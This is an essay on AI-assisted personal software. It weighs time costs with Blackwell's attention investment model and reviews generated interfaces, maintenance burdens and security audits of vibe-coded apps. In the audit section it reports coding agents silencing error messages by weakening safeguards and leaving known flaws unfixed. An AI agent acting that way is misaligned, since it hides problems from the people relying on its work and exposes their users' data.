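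Mint turned out to be a poor example, because its owner, Intuit, closed it in 2024. The novelist Robin Sloan also lost an app he used. He kept in touch with his parents and sister through Tapstack, an app for sending photos and short videos that disappeared after viewing, until its makers announced in 2019 that they were shutting it down. He first thought of setting up a group on Instagram or WhatsApp, but instead he made BoopSnoop, a messaging app with four users. Sloan (2020) writes in *An app can be a home-cooked meal* that it will never suddenly get a redesign or a flood of ads, and that it "won't change unless we want it to change". In its first two years he added one feature, at his mother's request. By the time he wrote *Five years of home-cooked apps* (2025), this control was what he had come to value most about such apps.

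Sloan has written code for most of his life, so he is one of Fried's dabblers. But people without his skills can have the same motive if they have lost an app they liked.

Lee Robinson complains that ready-made software has to suit everybody. He writes that someone who wanted to convert text from one format to another had to wade through hundreds of irrelevant menus and options. He isn't a neutral judge, because he has worked for Vercel, which earns hundreds of millions of dollars from hosting services, according to Arena's *The School of Lee*. Daniel Miessler (2025) goes further in *AI-enabled Self-software*, saying that lots of people who used to pay for workout apps or analytics software now write better versions for themselves, though those people could be programmers.

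Geoffrey Litt, a researcher quoted by Willison (2025), argues that companies came to develop software centrally and sell copies because code was expensive. If code became 100 times cheaper, he says, "build-buy tradeoffs often flip". That may happen, but cheaper code also helps companies that sell software. A company that makes a sleep tracker could use coding agents to add a version for twins, or cut its price. Westenberg expects AI's main effect to be improving the products people already use.

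### The work that remains

Westenberg argues that even with no technical barrier, people still have to know what they want, specify it, judge the result and try again. Westenberg calls this the "conceptualisation barrier" and suspects that vibe-coding demonstrations hide it by featuring apps with obvious rules, such as a to-do list or a calculator.

But much personal software is about as simple as a to-do list, partly because its maker can ignore everyone except the intended users. BoopSnoop needs no login and no way to add contacts, since its four users are already set. A few sentences can be enough to specify an app like this, whereas a company selling the same app to strangers would have to plan for lost passwords and blocked contacts.

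Some people also enjoy the work. Sloan compares himself to a home cook and says that making an app for people he loves is rewarding in almost the same way as cooking for them. He likens AI to a food processor for such cooks. But a food processor mostly helps people who already cook, which suggests that AI will mostly help people who already make software.

Putting a homemade app on a phone is less enjoyable. Sloan spent about a week on BoopSnoop, roughly half of it on Apple's procedures for proving who made an app. He changed nothing in the app in the year to February 2025, but its build number rose from 26 to 30, presumably because builds on Apple's testing service expire after 90 days. More than a year later, the programmer Christopher Meiklejohn found in *Software for One* (2026) that AI had made it practical to build tools for himself, but that keeping one on his phone still required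 processes designed for professional developers.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, though all of them are at least partly true. People will still do a task they dislike if it saves them from something worse, so whether they build their own apps depends on how much work that still takes and how much work an app would save them.

### Attention as an investment

In *First Steps in Programming* (2002), Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed a way to compare the two. His attention investment model treats attention as a currency, measured by how hard people concentrate and for how long. The model has four quantities. The cost is the attention it takes to get the work done. The investment is the attention someone spends on a program in the hope of a reward. The pay-off is the attention the program saves later. The risk is the chance that the program saves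 nothing, or even causes extra work.

One of Blackwell's examples is a spelling mistake that occurs throughout a document. Correcting each case by hand is slow but safe. A search-and-replace command is a tiny program that corrects every case at once, but it might also change words that were right. The command is probably worth the risk for a long document but not for a short one. Blackwell built a computer simulation of this choice, in which the simulated user first reads some of the text to estimate how much work there is.

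In this model, the same person can sensibly write a program for one task and do another by hand, so people don't divide into tinkerers and everyone else. People also act on their own estimates, which come from past experience. Someone might stay up late to press "record" on a video recorder because he doubts that he can program it correctly. If he could have programmed it, he loses sleep for nothing. Similarly, people who failed at BASIC in school may never try an app builder, even if they would probably succeed with it.

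A worked example shows how much AI could change the decision. Suppose a man who shares the care of his grandmother with two sisters spends ten minutes a week, or 520 minutes a year, working out the rota. An app could do this for him but would take 180 minutes to build and 180 minutes a year to maintain. If the attempt fails, he loses only the 180 minutes spent building.

A working app saves him 520 − 180 = 340 minutes in the first year, not counting the time he spent building it. If his chance of success is *p*, he can expect to save *p* × 340 minutes, and he spends 180 minutes building whether he succeeds or not. He can therefore expect to save time overall in the first year if *p* is greater than 180/340, or about 53 percent. If AI cuts the building time to 30 minutes, *p* only has to exceed 30/340, or about 9 percent. At Moore's success rate of about one in two, he was better off doing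 the rota by hand before AI, but is now better off trying to build the app.

Over two years the app would save 680 minutes, so the required chances fall to 26 and 4 percent. But the example understates the harm a failed app can do. Blackwell's definition of risk includes programs that make matters worse, and an app that drops one Tuesday from the rota could leave the grandmother alone for a day.

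### What a ready-made app changes

Suppose the brother could use a ready-made calendar app instead of doing the rota by hand, and that it would save him 200 minutes in the first year, after subtracting setup time. A homemade app that works would save 340 minutes, or 140 more. If it fails, he can still install the calendar app. Building his own therefore saves time overall only if his chance of success multiplied by 140 minutes is greater than the building time. He would need about a 21 percent chance of success if building took 30 minutes, and no chance would be high enough if it took 180.

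If the calendar app saves him 400 minutes, he shouldn't build his own, even if building takes no time and always works, because after upkeep his own app would save him 60 minutes less. Reducing the upkeep could change this. The table gives the chance of success he needs for building to be worthwhile in the first year.

| What a ready-made app saves | Building takes 180 minutes, upkeep 180 | Building takes 30 minutes, upkeep 180 | Building takes 30 minutes, upkeep 30 |
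|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because none exists | 53% | 9% | 6% |
| 200 minutes | Never pays | 21% | 10% |
| 400 minutes | Never pays | Never pays | 33% |

Blackwell leaves money out of the model, but it can be included by converting prices into time. If the better calendar app costs $40 a year and the brother values his time at $20 an hour, the price equals 120 minutes of his time, which reduces the app's advantage from 400 minutes to 280. If building his own takes 30 minutes and upkeep takes 180, he should then build it when his chance of success is above 50 percent. This assumes that using an AI costs him nothing extra.

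Judging by these invented numbers, homemade apps are likely to spread where ready-made software fits badly or doesn't exist, as with a rota for one family, because AI makes the biggest difference there. It makes much less difference for calorie counters and meditation apps, which Eugenia Kuyda expects homemade software to replace, because those products already do most of what people want. The brother had only one such problem to solve, and most people would need to keep having problems like his to reach the regular-use threshold.

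### Seeing a nuisance as an app

The brother can't decide whether an app is worth building if he has never thought of it. Xie and Xie (2026) argue in *Software as Content* that even vibe coding requires "product intent", meaning that people must have some idea of what they want to build before they start. This limits vibe coding to people who already think in terms of software. Someone else might spend ten minutes on the rota every Sunday for years and see it as part of looking after a grandmother.

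Moore calls this the imagination problem and considers it underrated. Blackwell's simulation produces a similar result. If programming looks like too much work or too risky at first glance, the simulated user never works out what it would involve, and so never discovers that it might be easy.

Digital Native's *The Personalization of Software* similarly argues that most people have neither the initiative nor the ideas to build apps, and expects more people to use personalized apps than to make them. It also cites figures showing that the site where people build apps with Lovable received three times as much web traffic as the address where Lovable hosts those apps, and interprets this as a sign that people build for themselves rather than for an audience. The figures could also mean that people build apps and then hardly use them.

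Ideas for software seem fairly common, since 59 percent of respondents in the survey had one for an app, tool or website. But having one idea is different from habitually noticing which of the week's chores an app could do. Moore suggests that products could help by offering templates or showing people what others like them have built. An assistant that knew about the rota could go further and propose the app.

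### Tools that arrive with the answer

Xie and Xie want to remove the need for product intent. In one of their examples, a driver with a provisional license and a dog asks for help renting a car in Sydney and returning it in Melbourne. An AI agent reads the rental companies' policies and responds with a small app that shows suitable cars, the rules on pets and an estimated total cost. It also offers to compare the surcharges for inexperienced drivers, and if the driver accepts, it adds a tab that lists them in a table. The driver never decides to build an app, and can abandon it after choosing a car.

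Xie and Xie built a working system but demonstrated it with a few scenarios instead of testing it on users. The system took around thirty seconds to produce the first version of an app, and it could look up information but not make a booking. It could also produce an app when nobody needed one. When a user wrote of feeling "kind of lost lately", it responded with a dashboard that put the user's emotional balance at 65 percent.

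Google's *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) had an AI answer 92 requests with custom interactive pages and asked raters to compare these with other formats. The raters preferred the custom page to an ordinary formatted chatbot answer 83 percent of the time. When the alternative was a page by a human web developer, they preferred the developer's page in 50 percent of comparisons and the AI's in 35 percent. But the raters saw finished pages and did not have to wait for the AI to generate them, which often took a minute or two. The study also did not measure whether people would stop using an app because of such a page.

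The technology improved quickly. Errors appeared in 60 percent of the pages generated with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's older and smaller models, and in none of those generated with Gemini 3. *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI answers in Google's search results could include interactive tools.

ChatGPT gained a similar feature, Intelligent UI, that October. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* that it can add buttons, forms and charts to an answer, or build a calculator or a game, and is available to free users. AI价值官 (2026), a Chinese technology column, asks in *模型长出交互界面，“手搓”AI应用要全面退潮了？* whether this will make people stop building AI apps by hand. It contrasts the feature with Claude's Artifacts, a separate workspace where people keep revising what they have made.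 With Intelligent UI, they don't have to open an app-building tool or know which app to download. AI价值官 expects calculators, to-do lists and trip planners to be most at risk, because people open them only for a specific need.

So far the feature has replaced few apps for at least one reviewer. Pathak (2026), in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, got a good bill splitter within seconds and a useful planner for a three-day trip to Goa. A Formula 1 app looked sleek, but it didn't update itself and showed only the top three drivers. A coffee-brewing guide had a timer that didn't work, even after a rebuild, and a journal that kept entries only for that session. Pathak would rather use a dedicated coffee app or vibe-code one. The two apps that worked well were for a single meal and a single trip, while the other two needed to save data or stay up to date. OpenAI could fix this by letting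 the tools save data, which would make the feature much more like an app builder.

### When the assistant does the job itself

An assistant can also do the task directly, without building an interface for it. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Work could turn information from a user's connected apps and files into documents and spreadsheets. Fried's accountants might use it to get their paperwork done without owning a new system. The assistant may well write throwaway code to do this, as a chatbot might to add up a baby's naps.

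The brother could do the same with his rota. If asking an assistant for it and checking the answer takes him one minute a week, or 52 minutes a year, he saves 468 minutes a year. A homemade app that takes 30 minutes to build and 30 minutes a year to maintain would save him 460 minutes in the first year, if he succeeds in building it. That is slightly less than the assistant saves him, but the app would save more from the second year on.

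An app works better than an assistant for tasks people do many times a day. If a parent records the start or end of a nap eight times a day, and telling an assistant takes ten seconds longer than pressing a button, the app saves about eight hours a year. A button is also easier to use while holding a baby, and both parents can see the same log without asking for it. Assistants are therefore more likely to replace apps for occasional tasks than for frequent ones.

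### Would this fulfil the forecast?

If assistants take over in these ways, everyone will have code written for them. Whether everyone will be making apps depends on the definition, and a sensible test is whether the person asked for a tool. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a bill splitter, tries it and asks for a tip button has vibe-coded a small app. Asking about restaurants in Goa and getting an answer with tabs doesn't count, because the AI chose the format.

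By this test, generated tools help meet the forecast's access threshold. A person with no training or subscription can now get a simple working tool by asking for one, though this can still fail, as Pathak's broken timer shows.

Interactive answers could also help countries reach the trial threshold sooner, since asking for a bill splitter is so easy that people may do it with no interest in software. Surveys would probably miss many of these people, because they wouldn't think they had built anything. If every interactive answer counted, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users could put many countries over the threshold within months. The forecast would then be true only under a loose definition of building software, much like Jensen Huang's claim that everybody is a programmer.

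When it comes to regular use, assistants are more likely to prove the forecast wrong. A man who asks an assistant for his rota each Sunday has no app to build or change. Only people who keep asking for tools, rather than answers or finished work, would count as building their own apps.

If people used assistants instead of apps, the forecasts would fare differently at the replacement threshold. Kuyda expects small subscription apps to disappear. Assistants could cause this, but software that people make and share would not have replaced those apps. Thomas Paul Mann's forecast would fail, because an answer in ChatGPT doesn't put a homemade app in anybody's dock. Amjad Masad's could still succeed, because it already allows for agents replacing many apps. People who relied on assistants would not have the control that Sloan values. If OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT or filled it with ads, they would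 have to accept the change or find another assistant, as Sloan's family had to find another app when Tapstack closed.

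## What happens after the first version works

Tom Scheinfeldt, a digital historian, logged his swimming workouts for years in Commit Swimming, an app that calculated yardage from sets he typed as plain text. When its developers began to drop the version for individuals in favor of one for team coaches, he found no other app in the App Store that could read plain text. In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Scheinfeldt (2026) describes how he had Claude build a replacement, Swim Log, which also tracks gym sessions, estimates calories and plans workouts.

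In October 2026 he moved his family's recipes into a second homemade app, Recipe Box. In November a third, Capture, replaced his notes app and the paper journal that held his to-do list. He subtitled his post "I may never buy an app again." He never looked at the code, and when he wants something changed, he asks Claude.

This result is very favorable to the forecast, but Scheinfeldt isn't a beginner. He had worked on software projects before, and he set up the code repository and the hosting himself. Capture was less than a month old when he wrote about it, so its upkeep had barely begun.

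His earlier project went less smoothly. About a year before, he had used Claude Code to make AcadiMeet, a scheduling app for academics. Claude asked him about the people who would use it, and he answered from his own preferences. He now thinks this was no substitute for listening to them, and that users probably won't want an app made this way. He plans to keep building for himself and for people whose needs he knows as well as his own.

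### The jobs that remain

Suppose a parent's sleep tracker works on its first evening. The app still needs a host, which somebody has to pay for, and the log needs a backup. Once the app is online, it also has to identify its users, usually with a login.

Other work comes up later. The hosting company might change its terms, and some bugs take months to appear. For example, a tracker built in June could be off by an hour when the clocks go back in autumn. If a babysitter starts logging naps too, the parents may want her to see today's entries but not their private notes. And if the parent who built the app loses interest, the other one may not know which account it runs on.

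A spreadsheet on one computer avoids several of these jobs because it has no host or login. So does an app that runs only on its maker's laptop. Much of the extra work comes from putting the app online.

### Was code ever the hard part?

Ivan Turkovic, who has built and maintained commercial software for more than twenty years, argues that writing code was never the hardest part. Someone has to decide what the program should do when things go wrong, keep it running and adapt it when the services it relies on change. He puts maintenance at 60 to 80 percent of the lifetime cost of software, though he cites no studies. He complains that demonstrations of vibe coding show an app being built but never "day thirty, or day three hundred". He expects nobody to be maintaining most of these apps by then, because their makers have neither the skills nor the desire.

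He also points out that a company spreads the work of maintenance over all its customers, while the maker of a homemade app does it all alone. If a company spends 2,000 hours a year maintaining a sleep tracker with a million users, that comes to about seven seconds of work per user. A parent who spends three hours a year maintaining her own tracker does 1,500 times as much. If a coding agent cut her time to ten minutes a year, she would still do more than 80 times as much, but few people would mind ten minutes.

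Personal software also needs less of what Turkovic describes. He concedes that "architecture barely matters" when an app has ten users and one feature. A sleep tracker has two users, and it doesn't have to handle a surge in traffic or satisfy strangers. Turkovic's examples include authentication, financial transactions and business systems, which are much more demanding.

Turkovic's claim about debugging has held up less well. He writes that better AI won't solve the problem, because someone must still understand a fix well enough to trust it. But Scheinfeldt now gets changes to his apps without reading any code. An agent could adapt the sleep tracker to a phone update or fix the error it makes on the night the clocks change. The parent may still have to notice problems, unless the agent regularly tests the app unprompted.

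Buying an app doesn't guarantee upkeep either. Commit Swimming's developers withdrew the version Scheinfeldt used, just as Intuit closed Mint.

Turkovic thinks most people shouldn't build software even if they can, because a doctor's time is better spent on patients. That depends on how long the app takes to make. After about 30 patients, the eye doctors' injection calculator had saved as much time as it took to build, but a homemade system for the whole clinic might never save that much.

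### Where the 170 flawed apps come from

An untrained builder can easily miss a privacy flaw, because an app that shows its records to strangers looks normal to its owner. The best-known statistic is that 170 of 1,645 apps made with the app builder Lovable had such a flaw. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* attributes the figure to a May 2025 study of "sampled" apps.

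The number comes from a March 2025 scan by two employees of Replit, a competitor of Lovable. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes first finding the flaw in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. The flaw let strangers get the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase. In 170 of them, or 10.3 percent, the database returned records without properly checking who had requested them.

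The sampled apps came from a showcase, where people presumably put their better projects, and the script checked only home pages, so the share among all Lovable apps could have been higher. Palmer lists phone numbers and payment details among the exposed data but doesn't count how many of the 170 projects exposed anything private.

Palmer says that Lovable denied the problem with Linkable, took the site down and then brought it back with a $2 fee. When he checked again in May, he could still read its records and add one marked as paid. By his account, a Lovable employee maintained the site, so the failure can't be blamed on an untrained builder.

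Lovable disputes that the flaw was its own, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their app, according to the US government's vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*. Protecting that data is hard for customers who can't read code.

### Larger searches in 2026

Security firms have since looked at many more apps. The Israeli firm Red Access found apps by searching Google and Bing for the builders' own web addresses, according to a Wired article quoted by Slashdot. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the Hamburg firm Crissy Field, working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, took its list of Lovable projects from a public web archive. Crissy Field examined the projects that keep their data in Supabase, the database service that Lovable apps use most.

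UpGuard checked websites that use Supabase, whether or not AI had built them. Abbi Labs summarizes the results in *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a sales page for a service that checks such sites. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) covers a search by the firm Claroc for apps made with the chatbot Grok.

| Who looked | What they examined | What they found |
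|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | 170 with inadequate access rules |
| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public items made with four companies' tools | About 5,000 with sensitive corporate data |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | 16,326 readable databases, 9,104 of them with personal data |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 sent records without a login, 7,403 of them with email addresses |
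| Claroc, November 2026 | Live apps made with Grok | 35,578 opened without signing in, many of them harmless |

These results don't show whether homemade apps are becoming more or less safe. Crissy Field found that 71 percent of the projects it examined sent records to visitors who hadn't logged in, but some records, such as a restaurant's menu, are meant to be public. The 21 percent whose records included email addresses are more worrying, though some people publish a contact address on purpose. Neither figure is comparable with Palmer's 10 percent, because he counted all showcased projects, not just those that use Supabase.

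Red Access's total is also uncertain. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports about 5,000 items with sensitive corporate data, but Wired reports that 5,000 apps were open to anyone and that close to 2,000 of those seemed to reveal private data. Amjad Masad of Replit replied that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior", and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public deliberately.

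Some exposures were clearly accidents. Axios checked several apps itself, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal finances. Red Access also found summaries of hospital patients' conversations with doctors, and a couple's planning app for a vacation in Belgium, which listed their hotel and dinner reservations. Some of the tools had made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Dor Zvi, who runs Red Access, said his mother uses Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about who can access what.

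### An audit of 200 apps

These searches examined apps from the outside. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) also examined the code. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source apps made with Claude Code or Lovable in which AI had written at least 90 percent of the code, then randomly selected 200 of the 984 web apps that were online. Four AI audits of each app produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. After duplicates were removed, two researchers checked every remaining report and confirmed 1,186 flaws. Ninety-one percent of the apps had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity.

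The audit didn't include a matching set of apps written by people, so the 91 percent figure doesn't establish that AI writes less secure software than programmers do. The apps were also larger than most personal software, with a median of 8,254 lines of code in the full collection. The 15 smallest apps in the audit averaged about two flaws each, compared with 12 in the largest group. A small personal app, such as a sleep tracker, would be safer still if strangers couldn't access it.

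More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the user never mentioned, such as checking what people type before using it. Others came from later changes. In 110 cases, the agent added a protection to one part of an app but not to another. In 100, it removed an error message by weakening a safeguard. Another 50 came from temporary code that the agent had marked for later and never finished. Seventy-two involved a task left to the user, such as updating an outdated component, that an untrained user may not know about.

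Deng and colleagues then took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short request in ordinary language, the flaw came back in 26 percent of runs. Part of the drop from 100 percent is luck, because they had chosen only cases that went wrong the first time. Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production cut the rate to 11 percent, and giving it security instructions cut it to 12 percent.

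Detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 46 percent, apparently because the agent followed them too literally. That result is mildly encouraging for people who don't know the technical terms. A more capable model did no better than the middle one. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent identified the risk but still left the code insecure.

### Fixes that miss older apps

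The companies have made their products safer. Lovable added a security scan in April 2025, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether an app had any access rules, not whether they were right. Lovable made private projects available for free in May 2025 and made projects private by default in December 2025, according to a company statement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*. On 30 October 2026, Supabase stopped making new database tables reachable from outside by default.

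These changes help a parent who builds her app today more than one who built hers last year. Supabase left existing tables unchanged, as Abbi Labs warns. Their owners have to change the settings themselves, and many won't know they have a database.

An app's maker can also lose privacy without changing the app. In February 2026, Lovable accidentally made the chats behind public projects visible again while reorganizing its permissions. The company admitted in a statement quoted in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* that many users had thought "public" meant only that others could see the finished app. A researcher said that Lovable had at first fixed the problem only for new projects.

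App builders could do much of this upkeep centrally, since they host the apps and could repair thousands at once. That would partly answer Turkovic's point about spreading the cost of maintenance, but it would also make owners more dependent on one company.

### Spreadsheets spread despite their errors

Untrained people have been making unreliable software for over forty years. In a 2008 review of research on spreadsheet errors, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii found that close to nine in ten audited spreadsheets contained at least one. People get only a few percent of their formulas wrong, but even a low error rate makes an error likely in a large spreadsheet. If 2 percent of formulas are wrong and errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of containing at least one.

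Some of these errors are expensive. Turkovic cites the copy-and-paste errors in an Excel risk model that contributed to JP Morgan's $6 billion loss in the "London Whale" trades. He concludes that spreadsheets are a warning against letting everyone build software. He may be right, but people kept using spreadsheets. People also make mistakes when they do arithmetic by hand, and most spreadsheet errors are small, and many go unnoticed.

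Unreliability alone is therefore unlikely to stop people from making apps. But employers and platforms have a reason to step in when an app exposes its database. Unlike a wrong total, which usually hurts the person or company that relies on it, an exposed database hurts everyone whose details are in it, and those people may never have chosen to use a homemade app.

### Rules and running costs

Axios reports that Red Access found the exposed apps while studying employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. An employer who finds patient records in a homemade app may well ban app builders or require approval for each app. Such rules could limit app building at work, where usage records show coding agents are most common, but they wouldn't affect a sleep tracker made at home.

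Apple's App Store guidelines restrict apps that download code to change what they do, which is a problem for an iPhone app that makes other apps. They also bar an app-generation service from submitting its customers' apps for them. A parent can avoid both rules by using a web page instead, but it can't do everything an installed app can. Scheinfeldt reports that the writer Ian Bogost, who has made a dozen or more programs for himself with AI, worries that large platforms still decide what such software may do.

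An app can keep costing money after it works. Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal* describes a Mac app builder that provides 200 credits a month and sells more to users who run out. A parent who pays $20 a month for an app builder that also hosts her tracker would spend $240 a year, as much as six commercial apps at $40 each. Building apps at that price makes sense for someone who replaces ten subscriptions, but building a single app makes sense only if a free chatbot can make it. If an app sends requests to an AI model each time someone uses it, its cost also rises with use.

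### How long homemade apps last

There don't seem to be good figures on how long people keep using the apps they make. In *Vibecoding*, Jon Turow describes "disposable apps" that people build for an immediate need, much as they might make a spreadsheet for one analysis. He gives no numbers, and he is an investor in the company behind Bolt, an app builder.

In the apps that Deng and colleagues collected, the median time between the first and last saved change was 8.4 days, and for 85 percent it was 90 days or less. This could mean that most makers soon gave up, but it could equally mean that the apps worked and needed nothing more, or that the researchers collected some while they were still new. Robin Sloan's family was still using BoopSnoop after five years, though he rarely changed it.

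The Platformer reviewer was using three homemade apps after a month, but only one did anything useful that existing App Store apps couldn't. A novelty like that might not last, whereas Scheinfeldt had already needed an app like Swim Log for several years.

Some apps don't have to last. A family can stop using a sleep tracker when the baby no longer needs one, and a trip planner when they get home. But disposable apps alone are unlikely to reach the replacement threshold, because most of the software people rely on, such as email and calendars, has to keep working for years.
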